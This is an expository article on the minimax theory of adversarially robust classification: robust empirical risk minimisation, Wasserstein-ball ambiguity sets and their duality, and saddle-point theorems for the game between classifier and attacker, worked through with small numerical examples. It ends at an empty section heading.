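# The minimax theory of adversarial learning: saddle points, risk bounds and consistency in robust classification

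## Robust classification as a min-max problem

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. Learning algorithms choose the rule from labelled examples, and practitioners usually judge it by its error rate on new inputs from the same source. This error rate assumes that nobody tampers with the inputs, but tampering can often turn a correct answer into a wrong one. For example, image classifiers with high accuracy fail on pictures altered in ways people cannot see. The goal of robust classification is to find rules that stay correct under every alteration within set limits. Its minimax theory treats the task as a game in which a learner picks a rule to minimize a loss and an attacker alters inputs to maximize it. The attacker alters inputs at test time, after training; corruption of the training data is a separate subject.

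### Origins

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a two-player game before the minimax theory was developed. The filter loses utility for each feature it measures and each mistake it makes. The spammer gains utility when a malicious message gets through, loses utility for each feature altered, and can alter only malicious messages. The game is therefore not zero-sum. The paper proved that a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone) always exists when each alteration either lowers the spammer's utility by one unit or is impossible. Computing equilibria was not feasible in general, so the paper studied a single exchange: the filter starts out unaware of the spammer, the spammer responds optimally, and the filter adapts to that response.

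Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, date the surge of interest in the subject to work on image classifiers from 2013 and 2015. Most later theory uses the formulation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), who traced it back through robust optimisation to the statistician Abraham Wald. In this formulation, the attacker can make any alteration within set limits without penalty but none beyond them, and the attacker's gain equals the learner's loss. Mądry and colleagues showed that most earlier attacks and defences approximately solve one half of this problem. They approximated the attacker's half with projected gradient steps, which are small changes to the input in the direction that increases the loss, kept within the limits.

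### The objective

Let $P$ be the unknown distribution of pairs $(x,y)$, where $x$ is an input with $d$ coordinates and $y$ is its label. The hypothesis class $H$ is the set of rules the learner may choose from. A loss $\ell(h(x),y)$ scores the output of rule $h$ against the true label; the 0-1 loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The attack set $A(x)$ contains the inputs that an attacker may substitute for $x$, usually all points within a distance $\varepsilon$, the attack radius. Under the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which is common for images, the attacker may change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ at once. Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, allow the attack set to be any closed, convex and symmetric shape centred on $x$, provided the shape is the same for every $x$.

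The adversarial risk of $h$ is its expected loss when the worst point of the attack set replaces every input:

$$R_\varepsilon(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}\ell(h(x'),y)\Big].$$

Its empirical form averages the same quantity over $n$ training examples:

$$\hat R_\varepsilon(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{x'\in A(x_i)}\ell(h(x'),y_i).$$

With $\varepsilon=0$ both reduce to the ordinary risks. The min-max objective is then

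$$\min_{h\in H}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}\ell(h(x'),y)\Big].$$

The maximum is inside the expectation, so the attacker chooses a separate alteration for each example. The attacker also moves last and, as Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) explain in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, knows both the classifier and the true label. The attack doesn't change the label, so a positive input still counts as positive wherever the attacker moves it. This assumption is reasonable for small $\varepsilon$ but doubtful for large $\varepsilon$.

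Attacking a given classifier solves the inner maximisation, and training solves the outer minimisation. If the objective is low, the classifier's expected loss is low under every attack within the limits, including attacks not yet invented. Because $P$ is unknown, the learner cannot compute the expectation and instead minimises $\hat R_\varepsilon$ over $H$, which is called robust empirical risk minimisation (robust ERM). Hanneke and Shaeiri treat robust ERM as the formal version of adversarial training, the standard practical defence.

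### An example on a line

Suppose the population consists of four points on a line, each with probability 1/4. The negatives are at −2 and −1, and the positives are at 0.2 and 2. The hypothesis class contains every rule of the form "predict positive above $t$", and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

The threshold $t=0$ separates the points perfectly, so its ordinary risk is 0. Now let the attacker move each point by up to 0.5. The positive at 0.2 can move to −0.3, below the threshold, while the other three points cannot cross it, so the adversarial risk of $t=0$ is 1/4. A threshold has adversarial risk 0 only if it is at least −0.5, the highest value the negative at −1 can reach, and below −0.3, the lowest value the positive at 0.2 can reach. All thresholds in $[-0.5, -0.3)$ have adversarial risk 0, but ordinary risk does not distinguish them from the other thresholds in $[-1, 0.2)$,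 which also have ordinary risk 0.

At radius 0.7 the attacker can move the middle negative point up to −0.3 and the middle positive point down to −0.5, so their attack sets overlap. Whatever label a rule gives to a location in the overlap, the attacker can move the point with the opposite label there. No threshold has adversarial risk below 1/4. The threshold $t=0$ attains that value, whereas $t=-0.4$, which had zero adversarial risk at radius 0.5, now misclassifies both middle points under attack and has adversarial risk 1/2.

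### What "excess" is measured against

Theorems in this field usually bound an excess adversarial risk, which is the adversarial risk of the learned rule minus one of three benchmarks. Hanneke and Shaeiri use the lowest adversarial risk in the class $H$. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, use the lowest adversarial risk attainable by any measurable classifier. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, use the ordinary Bayes risk, the lowest error rate any classifier could reach without an attacker.

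These can be far apart, as the four points show. In the last row of the table, the class contains only thresholds of 1.5 and above. Every rule in it misclassifies both positives in the worst case at radius 0.7, since an adversary can move even the positive at 2 down to 1.3.

| Rule and class | Radius | Adversarial risk | Excess over best in class | Excess over best classifier under attack | Excess over Bayes risk |
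|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t=0$, all thresholds | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| $t=0$, all thresholds | 0.7 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| $t=1.5$, thresholds from 1.5 up | 0.7 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The excess over the Bayes risk is the sum of three gaps, which in the last row are $0+\tfrac14+\tfrac14$. The estimation error is the gap between the learned rule and the best in its class, and more data can reduce it. The approximation error is the gap between the best in the class and the best classifier of any kind under attack, and only a richer class can reduce it. The third gap, between the best classifier under attack and the Bayes risk, depends on the distribution and the radius. Zhang and colleagues isolate it as the increase in risk that the attack causes and no learner can reduce. A classifier can therefore be wrong half the time even when a theorem guarantees that its excess over the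 best in the class goes to zero.

### Two meanings of "minimax"

In the attack game, the distribution $P$ is fixed and the maximum is over alterations of the inputs. The minimax estimator is the hypothesis that minimises the empirical worst-case risk. In robust ERM, which is one form of this estimator, the worst case is taken separately for each training example. Another form takes it over all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the training sample, a measure of how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another.

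Statisticians use the same word for the best guarantee over a family of distributions. Zhang and colleagues study

$$\inf_{\hat f}\ \sup_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{excess adversarial risk of }\hat f\,\big],$$

where $\hat f$ ranges over all procedures that turn $n$ examples into a classifier, and $\mathcal P$ is a family of distributions that share, say, a degree of smoothness. The speed at which this quantity shrinks with $n$ is the minimax rate. Against the Bayes risk it does not shrink to zero, because the cost of the attack puts a floor under it.

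That formula contains both kinds of maximum, since the adversarial risk includes one over alterations. Robust ERM, which minimizes the adversarial risk on the training sample, does not guarantee the best rate over a family. Hanneke and Shaeiri recall that it can fail even when some hypothesis in the class has zero adversarial risk, and they reach the optimal sample size by combining many robust ERMs trained on random subsamples.

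### From the sample to the population

The gap between $\hat R_\varepsilon$ and $R_\varepsilon$ decides how much a low training value is worth. Write $\ell_\varepsilon(h;(x,y))$ for the largest loss of $h$ over the attack set of $x$. The adversarial risk is the ordinary risk for this worst-case loss, so the classical argument for empirical risk minimisation, as Bach (2020), in *Learning theory from first principles*, sets it out, carries over line by line. Let $\hat h$ minimise the empirical adversarial risk over $H$, let $h_0$ minimise the true one, and let

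$$D=\sup_{h\in H}\big|R_\varepsilon(h)-\hat R_\varepsilon(h)\big|$$

be the uniform deviation, the largest error that the sample makes about any hypothesis in the class. Adding and subtracting the empirical risks gives

$$R_\varepsilon(\hat h)-R_\varepsilon(h_0)=\big[R_\varepsilon(\hat h)-\hat R_\varepsilon(\hat h)\big]+\big[\hat R_\varepsilon(\hat h)-\hat R_\varepsilon(h_0)\big]+\big[\hat R_\varepsilon(h_0)-R_\varepsilon(h_0)\big].$$

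The outer brackets are each at most $D$. The middle one is at most zero because $\hat h$ has the lowest empirical risk in the class, so the excess risk of $\hat h$ over the best in the class is at most $2D$. If the optimiser stops short of the minimum, the bound increases by the remaining gap in empirical risk.

The bound must cover the whole class, even though only $\hat h$ and $h_0$ appear, because $\hat h$ depends on the sample, as *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (van der Laan, 2026) stresses. For a hypothesis fixed in advance, such as $h_0$, the empirical risk is an average of $n$ independent terms and differs from the true risk by order $1/\sqrt n$. This argument does not apply to $\hat h$, which the learner chose because its empirical risk on that sample was low. Suppose the training set in the example contains −2, −1 and 2 but not 0.2. At radius 0.5, the threshold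 $t=1$ then has empirical adversarial risk 0 but true adversarial risk 1/4.

For a class of $K$ hypotheses and the 0-1 loss, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between each hypothesis's empirical and true risk, and a union bound extends this to all $K$ at once. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess risk is at most $\sqrt{2\log(2K/\delta)/n}$. For 100 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 0.041. Increasing the number of hypotheses to 10,000 raises it only to about 0.051, because the bound depends on $K$ through its logarithm.

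The size of an infinite class can instead be measured by its covering number at precision $\eta$, the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class lies within $\eta$ of one of them. One example is the class of thresholds $t$ between −3 and 3 with the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y(x-t))$ for labels $y=\pm1$. An attack of radius $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon$ inside the maximum, but shifting $t$ by 0.1 still changes the loss by at most 0.1. Thirty thresholds spaced 0.2 apart therefore cover the class at precision 0.1, and $D$ is at most 0.2 plus the largest deviation among those thirty. A finer grid reduces the 0.2 but requires more thresholds. In a class with $k$ parameters, the covering number typically grows like $(1/\eta)^k$, and Bach calculates that the best compromise leaves a deviation of order $\sqrt{(k/n)\log(n/k)}$.

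Rademacher complexity measures instead how well a class can fit pure noise. Attach to each training example $z_i=(x_i,y_i)$ a fair coin flip $\sigma_i=\pm1$, and ask how strongly the most obliging hypothesis correlates with the flips:

$$\mathrm{Rad}_n=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{h\in H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell_\varepsilon(h;z_i)\Big].$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathrm{Rad}_n$ is zero for a single hypothesis and 1/2 for a class that can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers on the sample. To relate it to deviations between population and empirical risk, we use an imaginary second sample in place of the population. Swapping an example with its counterpart in the second sample does not change the expected supremum of the difference between the two empirical risks, so we can insert random signs into that difference. It follows that the expected value of $\sup_h\,(R_\varepsilon(h)-\hat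 R_\varepsilon(h))$ is at most $2\,\mathrm{Rad}_n$. For the class that can produce every pattern, this bound equals 1, which is trivial because both risks lie between 0 and 1.

The attack makes the complexity harder to compute. Without it, a Lipschitz loss can be removed from the calculation, and Bach obtains a complexity of order $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension for linear rules of bounded norm. Under attack, the loss at $x$ depends on the values of $h$ across the whole attack set, so the loss can no longer be removed directly. *Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025) instead bounds the complexity through covering numbers at many precisions. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reasons in the opposite direction, from a large gap between training and test performance under attack to the conclusion that the class of worst-case losses must be complex.

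The factor of two loosens the bound only slightly, but the supremum can make it needlessly loose, because it includes the deviations of hypotheses that $\hat h$ would never resemble. Van der Laan shows how bounds restricted to hypotheses near $h_0$ can improve on the $1/\sqrt n$ rate when hypotheses with small excess risk also have losses that differ little from those of $h_0$.

### Consistency of a loss and of an estimator

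The number of errors changes in jumps as the classifier varies, so in practice training minimises a surrogate loss such as the hinge. Frank and Niles-Weed call a surrogate adversarially consistent if, for every data distribution, every sequence of functions that drives the adversarial surrogate risk to its minimum also drives the adversarial error rate to its minimum. The definition involves no sample, because it assumes the learner knows the data distribution $P$ and may use any measurable function. If the loss is inconsistent, avoidable errors can remain even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. Work on ordinary classification often calls consistency calibration, but the adversarial literature uses that word for a different, related idea.

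An estimator is statistically consistent if its excess adversarial risk, relative to a specified benchmark, tends to zero as $n$ grows. Kim and Kwon prove a result of this kind for the best classifier under attack. They replace the hard radius with a cost that rises smoothly with the distance moved, and they bound the excess risk by a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the population. Their loss directly extends the 0-1 loss to classifiers that output probabilities, so the question of surrogate consistency does not arise.

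## From perturbed inputs to a ball of distributions

Robust ERM takes the worst case one example at a time. An attack also changes the distribution of examples from $P$ to some nearby distribution $Q$. This connects robust classification to distributionally robust optimisation, which judges each decision by its worst expected loss over a set of distributions, called the ambiguity set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the field to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a vendor should order when the vendor knows only the mean and variance of demand. For attacks on inputs, a natural ambiguity set is a ball in Wasserstein distance, because this distance depends on how far the inputs move.

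### Wasserstein distance

To turn $P$ into $Q$, one has to move probability mass. A coupling $\gamma$ is a plan for doing so: it states how much mass travels from each point $z$ to each point $z'$. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ charges every unit of mass the $p$-th power of the distance $d(z,z')$ it travels, and uses the cheapest plan:

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

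Suppose $P$ has all its mass at 0, while $Q$ has three quarters at 0 and one quarter at 2. The only plan moves a quarter of the mass by 2, so the order-1 distance is $\tfrac14\cdot 2=0.5$ and the order-2 distance is $\sqrt{\tfrac14\cdot 4}=1$. Higher orders give more weight to long moves, and as $p$ grows the distance approaches the order-infinity distance, which here is 2, the length of the longest move in the plan. Pydi and Jog (2022) show in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that $W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon$ exactly when some plan turns $P$ into $Q$ without moving any mass farther than $\varepsilon$, except possibly a set of probability zero. Because $W_p$ never decreases as $p$ grows, the order-infinity ball lies inside the order-2 ball with the same center and radius, which lies inside the order-1 ball.

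In classification, each point is a pair $z=(x,y)$, so the distance has to cover labels too. Tu and colleagues add 1 to the distance between two inputs if their labels differ. An order-1 ball of radius 0.1 therefore contains distributions in which a tenth of the examples have the wrong label, but an order-infinity ball of radius below 1 contains no such distributions, since changing even one label counts as a move of length 1.

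Other measures of difference, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, suit this purpose less well. This divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same point and ignores the distance between points. A ball in this divergence around a training sample contains only distributions on the training points, so it excludes any attack that moves an input to a new point. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) compares the grey levels of a photograph that has lost some contrast with those of the original and of a version too dark to make out. The divergence from the original is 5.05, but the divergence from the dark version is only 2.33. The order-1 Wasserstein distances are 30.7 and 84.0, which correctly place the original closer.

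### The transport map

Tu and colleagues use a map to get from perturbed inputs to a Wasserstein ball. Fix a hypothesis $h$, and let $T_h$ send each example $(x,y)$ to $(x^*,y)$, where $x^*$ is a point of the attack set $A(x)$ at which the loss $\ell(h(x'),y)$ is largest. If $(x,y)$ follows $P$, then $T_h(x,y)$ follows a new distribution $P'$, the pushforward of $P$ by $T_h$. By the definition of $x^*$,

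$$R_\varepsilon(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(h(x^*),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P'}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big],$$

so the adversarial risk under $P$ equals the ordinary risk under $P'$.

The map is itself a transport plan from $P$ to $P'$. It leaves labels alone and moves no input farther than $\varepsilon$. The cheapest plan can't cost more than this one, which gives

$$W_p(P,P')^p\le\mathbb{E}_P\big[d(x,x^*)^p\big]\le\varepsilon^p.$$

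Hence $P'$ lies in the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $P$, whatever the order. The worst distribution in the ball is at least as bad as $P'$, and therefore

$$R_\varepsilon(h)\ \le\ \sup_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the worst-case-distribution risk.

The earlier example has four equally likely points, with negatives at −2 and −1 and positives at 0.2 and 2. For the threshold $t=0$ and attacks of radius 0.5, the map can move the positive at 0.2 to 0, which the rule labels negative, and leave the other points in place. The ordinary error under the new distribution is 1/4, which equals the adversarial risk of this threshold. The order-1 distance between the two distributions is only $0.2/4=0.05$, a tenth of the radius.

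The new distribution depends on $h$, because changing the threshold changes the worst points. A learner comparing many hypotheses therefore has no single $P'$ to study. Taking the supremum over the ball removes this dependence, and Tu and colleagues derive their risk bounds from the order-1 version of the inequality. They concede that using the worst case over the ball, instead of solving for the map, may make the bounds loose.

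### When the map exists

The reduction assumes that every attack set contains a point that maximizes the loss. This holds for the 0-1 loss, which has only two values, and for any loss that is continuous in the input when the attack set is closed and bounded. In other cases the loss may approach its supremum without reaching it. The inequality usually still holds, because a map to points whose loss is within $\eta$ of the supremum gives the same bound up to $\eta$, which can then shrink to zero.

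Measurability is harder to guarantee. For $P'$ to be a distribution, the set of examples that the map sends into any given region must have a well-defined probability. Choosing a worst point separately for each of uncountably many inputs does not ensure this. Even the adversarial risk can be undefined. Pydi and Jog note that the points within $\varepsilon$ of a Borel set (the standard kind of set that is assigned a probability) need not form a Borel set. In $\mathbb{R}^d$, they make the risk well defined by using the larger family of Lebesgue measurable sets.

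*Nonasymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) explicitly assumes a measurable map from inputs to the worst points in its version of the reduction. Measurability is not a problem on a training sample, because the map only has to choose $n$ points.

### Where the bound is loose

An order-1 ball limits the average distance that mass moves, while the per-example attack limits how far each example moves. An attacker who can choose any distribution in the ball can therefore leave most examples unchanged and use the whole budget to move a few.

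Suppose all the mass of $P$ lies at 0, the loss is 0 for $z<1$ and 1 for $z\ge 1$, and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The per-example attacker can move each point by at most 0.1, so the adversarial risk is 0. The order-1 attacker can move a tenth of the mass from 0 to 1, since the average distance moved is then 0.1, and this raises the expected loss to 0.1. In order 2, moving a share $q$ of the mass by 1 gives a distribution at distance $\sqrt q$ from $P$, so $q$ can be at most 0.01. For general order $p$, the largest expected loss is $0.1^p$, which tends to 0 as $p$ grows.

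The gap can also be large when some examples are within the attacker's reach. Let $P$ be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, with the same loss and radius. The per-example attacker can push only the top tenth of the mass over the edge, so the adversarial risk is 0.1. The order-1 attacker does best by moving the nearest mass first. Moving all the mass within distance $r$ of the edge requires an average displacement of $r^2/2$. The limit of 0.1 therefore allows $r\approx0.447$, which gives a risk of about 0.447.

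| Order of the ball | Worst-case risk, all mass at 0 | Worst-case risk, uniform on [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.447 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.311 |
| 10 | $10^{-10}$ | 0.153 |
| Infinity | 0 | 0.1 |

Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, prove a general version of this result. The worst-case probability of landing in a closed region equals the original probability of the larger region made up of all points within some distance $r$ of it. For the per-example attack, $r$ is $\varepsilon$. For the order-1 ball, $r$ is the distance at which the attacker's budget runs out, which is at least $\varepsilon$ and can be several times as large. The formula needs an adjustment when mass sits exactly at distance $r$, as in the example with all mass at 0, because the budget may be enough to move only part of that mass.

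This difference can change which hypothesis the learner prefers. *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances* (Lee and Raginsky, 2017) considers uniform data on $[0,1]$ and two hypotheses. The cautious one has loss 1 everywhere, and the fragile one has loss 0 below 1 but a large loss $\alpha$ from 1 upward. With $\alpha=100$ and a radius of 0.001, the fragile hypothesis has adversarial risk $100\times0.001=0.1$, which is lower than the cautious one's risk of 1. Its order-1 worst-case risk is about 4.5, so a learner who minimises this upper bound on adversarial risk picks the cautious hypothesis. With 20 training examples, a learner who minimises the order-1 risk around the sample picks the cautious hypothesis whenever at least one example lies above 0.9, which happens 88% of the time. Lee and Raginsky regard this as an advantage because they are concerned with data that drift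 between training and use, but the cautious hypothesis is the wrong choice against an attacker who can move each input by at most 0.001.

If the loss changes by at most $L$ times the distance a point moves, Gao and Kleywegt show that no distribution in the order-1 ball raises the expected loss by more than $L\varepsilon$. The adversarial risk and the worst-case-distribution risk then both lie between the ordinary risk and the ordinary risk plus $L\varepsilon$. For the threshold $t=0$ on the four points, with the hinge loss and radius 0.5, the ordinary risk is 0.2 and the adversarial risk is 0.45. With labels fixed, the worst-case-distribution risk over the order-1 ball is 0.7, which equals the upper bound. The attacker reaches it by moving the positive point at 0.2 a distance of 2 and leaving the other three in place.

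If the attacker may also change labels, with each change counting as a move of distance 1, the attacker does best by spending the budget on relabeling the points at −2 and 2, which raises the order-1 risk to 1.7. Lee and Raginsky's smoothness constant for the hinge loss accounts for such label changes, so it is at least twice the largest absolute score the classifier gives any input. Much of the slack in an order-1 bound can therefore come from label changes that the original attacker could not make.

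### Replacing the supremum by one multiplier

A supremum over all distributions in a ball looks impossible to compute. Gao and Kleywegt, and independently Blanchet and Murthy, proved that it equals a minimum over a single number. Write $f(z)=\ell(h(x),y)$ for the loss of a fixed hypothesis. Then

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[f(z)]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^p+\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\sup_{z'}\big\{f(z')-\lambda\,d(z,z')^p\big\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

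The multiplier $\lambda$ replaces the attacker's budget with a penalty. The attacker may move each example anywhere, but the attacker's objective is reduced by $\lambda$ per unit of transport cost. Only the original distribution $P$ appears on the right, so on a training sample the expectation is an average of $n$ separate maximisations.

One direction of the equality follows directly from the definition of the inner supremum, written $\varphi_\lambda(z)$. For every $z'$, it is at least $f(z')-\lambda d(z,z')^p$, so $f(z')\le\varphi_\lambda(z)+\lambda d(z,z')^p$. Averaging over a transport plan from $P$ to $Q$ under which the mean of $d(z,z')^p$ is at most $\varepsilon^p$ gives $\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\le\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_\lambda]+\lambda\varepsilon^p$ for every $\lambda\ge 0$.

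For the other direction, Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treat the worst-case risk as a function of the budget $\varepsilon^p$. This function is concave, because an attacker who mixes two distributions gets at least the same mixture of their expected losses for the same mixture of their transport costs. A concave function is the lower envelope of the straight lines above it, and the slopes of those lines are the values of the multiplier $\lambda$. The optimal $\lambda$ therefore measures how much a small increase in the budget would add to the risk.

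In the example with all mass at 0, the attacker facing price $\lambda$ either stays at 0 and gains nothing or moves to 1 and gains $1-\lambda$. The formula for order 1 becomes

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \big\{0.1\lambda+\max(0,\,1-\lambda)\big\}.$$

The expression equals $1-0.9\lambda$ for $\lambda<1$, where it decreases, and $0.1\lambda$ for $\lambda>1$, where it increases. Its minimum is therefore 0.1, at $\lambda=1$, which matches the direct calculation. For order 2, the coefficient 0.1 becomes 0.01, and so does the minimum. For the uniform distribution and order 1, the expression is $0.1\lambda+1/(2\lambda)$ when $\lambda\ge1$. Its minimum is 0.447, at $\lambda\approx2.24$. At that $\lambda$, $1/\lambda$ is the distance $r$ at which the budget ran out.

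The optimal penalty rate also determines the attack, which moves each example to a point that maximizes the loss minus the penalty for moving there. Gao and Kleywegt show that for a sample of $n$ examples, if a worst-case distribution exists, then one exists with at most $n+1$ points. At most one example splits between two destinations, and every other example moves as a whole. When all mass lies at 0, nine tenths of it stays and one tenth moves to 1.

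Both original proofs assume that the loss is upper semicontinuous, which means that it takes the higher value wherever it jumps. Zhang, Yang and Gao assume only that the expectation and the supremum can be exchanged, and they prove that the formula fails without this condition. The exchange is possible for a finite sample, and for any measurable loss on $\mathbb{R}^d$.

The order $p$ of the ball must also suit the loss, because the worst-case risk is infinite at every positive radius if the loss grows faster than the $p$-th power of the distance. For example, with the loss $z^2$, all mass at 0 and an order-1 ball of radius $\varepsilon$, moving a share $q$ of the mass a distance $\varepsilon/q$ uses the whole budget. The expected loss is then $\varepsilon^2/q$, which grows without bound as $q$ shrinks. A per-example attacker, who can move each point by at most $\varepsilon$, can raise the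 expected loss only to $\varepsilon^2$.

At order infinity the price disappears, and the limit on each move takes its place. Zhang, Yang and Gao prove that

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[f(z)]=\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{z':\,d(z,z')\le\varepsilon}f(z')\Big]$$

if the distance is continuous and the space is complete and separable, as $\mathbb{R}^d$ is. They also construct an artificial, discontinuous distance on a square for which the left side is 1 and the right side 0. Liu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for labelled data, with labels fixed, bounded data, and a continuous loss and predictor. Under these conditions the adversarial risk of a hypothesis equals its worst-case-distribution risk over the order-infinity ball, so the looseness in the reduction comes from using a finite order or from allowing label changes. The order-infinity ball is also the setting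 for exact minimax theorems, which *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) calls a central tool for analysing surrogate losses under attack.

### Ambiguity sets from moment constraints

An ambiguity set can also consist of all distributions with certain averages, which leads to a different minimax classifier. Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, admit every distribution whose inputs match the training inputs and whose average products of input and label are close to those in the sample. The adversary therefore chooses only how labels depend on inputs. The learner may use any decision rule, including a randomised one, and can solve the game by finding the distribution in the set that makes labels hardest to predict and then choosing a best response to it. For the squared loss this gives least-squares regression. For the 0-1 loss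 it gives a randomised linear classifier, the maximum entropy machine, whose training loss is a variant of the hinge, $\max(0,(1-m)/2,-m)$, where $m$ is the label times the linear score. Mazuelas, Shen and Pérez (2020), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification*, develop a related family of minimax risk classifiers with performance guarantees. Gao and Kleywegt object that moment conditions rarely match what an analyst knows. Kuhn and colleagues add that very different distributions can share the same moments, so the set still contains implausible ones even when data are plentiful, whereas a Wasserstein ball can shrink towards the sample. For robust classification, the main limitation of Farnia and Tse's set is that the adversary cannot move inputs, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who does.

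## When the game between classifier and attacker has a saddle point

In the min-max objective, the attacker moves second, already knowing the classifier. Suppose instead that the attacker had to commit first to how the inputs of each class would move, and the learner then chose the best classifier for the altered data. Moving second never hurts, so the attacker can force at most as much error in this order as in the original one. If the two amounts are equal, the order of moves doesn't matter. A classifier and an attack that attain this common value form a saddle point, since neither side gains by changing only its own choice.

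### The theorem for two classes

Let $P_+(S)$ be the probability that an example is positive and its input lies in the region $S$, and define $P_-$ in the same way for negatives. An attacker who commits first replaces these with $Q_+$ and $Q_-$, each within order-infinity Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. No input then moves farther than $\varepsilon$, and no label changes. The best reply is to predict the likelier label at each location, which errs on the other one. If $Q_+$ and $Q_-$ have densities $q_+$ and $q_-$, the remaining error is the Bayes risk

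$$B(Q_+,Q_-)=\int\min\big(q_+(x),\,q_-(x)\big)\,dx.$$

Pydi and Jog proved that in $\mathbb{R}^d$ the two orders of play give the same value:

$$\min_{h}\ R_\varepsilon(h)\;=\;\max_{\substack{W_\infty(P_+,Q_+)\le\varepsilon\\ W_\infty(P_-,Q_-)\le\varepsilon}}B(Q_+,Q_-).$$

The minimum is over all measurable classifiers, and both sides are attained. According to Frank and Niles-Weed, the original theorem requires both classes to have densities. Their version drops this condition, so it also covers distributions concentrated on finitely many points, such as a training sample.

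The two optimal choices form a saddle point. Let $V$ be the common value. The optimal classifier's error under the optimal attack is at most $V$, because no attack can raise this classifier's error above $V$. It is also at least $V$, because no classifier has error below $V$ on data altered by the optimal attack. The error is therefore exactly $V$, and neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

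### Why the two values agree

For finitely many examples, the theorem reduces to a matching problem. Say that a positive and a negative example conflict if their attack sets share a location. No classifier gets both right under attack, because it gives the shared location only one label. If no examples in a collection conflict, a classifier can get them all right by predicting positive wherever the positives can move and negative wherever the negatives can move. The lowest adversarial risk is therefore the smallest total probability of a set of examples that contains at least one member of every conflicting pair.

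An attacker who moves first can match positive probability with an equal amount of negative probability from conflicting examples, and move each match to a shared location. Every classifier is then wrong on at least half of the matched probability. Conflicts only link a positive with a negative, so by the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest amount of positive probability the attacker can match equals the smallest total probability that the set described above can have.

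In the earlier example with four points on a line, only the negative at −1 and the positive at 0.2 conflict at radius 0.7. The attacker can move both to −0.4 and force an error of 1/4, which is the adversarial risk of the best threshold.

For general distributions with equally likely classes, Pydi and Jog show that the lowest adversarial risk is $\tfrac12(1-D)$, where $D$ is the smallest fraction of positives left unpaired when each positive can pair only with a negative within $2\varepsilon$. The limit is $2\varepsilon$ because the attacker can move each point by up to $\varepsilon$, so it can move both points in a pair to their midpoint.

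Pydi and Jog assume that midpoints exist when they extend the theorem beyond $\mathbb{R}^d$. Without midpoints, two points can be within $2\varepsilon$ of each other even though an attacker with radius $\varepsilon$ cannot move either one. This happens when any two distinct points are at distance 1 and $\varepsilon = 1/2$. With the assumption, they still obtain equal values, and choices arbitrarily close to a saddle point always exist, but they do not guarantee that a best classifier exists.

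Their proof in $\mathbb{R}^d$ takes another route, through a property of enlarged regions. Let $G$ be the region that a classifier labels positive, and let $G^\varepsilon$ contain every point within $\varepsilon$ of it. Negatives in $G^\varepsilon$ are the ones the attacker can turn into errors. For two regions, $(G_1\cup G_2)^\varepsilon=G_1^\varepsilon\cup G_2^\varepsilon$, while $(G_1\cap G_2)^\varepsilon$ lies inside $G_1^\varepsilon\cap G_2^\varepsilon$. Therefore

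$$P_-\big((G_1\cup G_2)^\varepsilon\big)+P_-\big((G_1\cap G_2)^\varepsilon\big)\le P_-(G_1^\varepsilon)+P_-(G_2^\varepsilon).$$

Set functions with this property, known as 2-alternating capacities, come from robust statistics. Peter Huber and Volker Strassen used them in 1973 to find the hardest pair of distributions to tell apart when each is known only approximately. Pydi and Jog apply that theory to the attack game.

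### Two normal distributions

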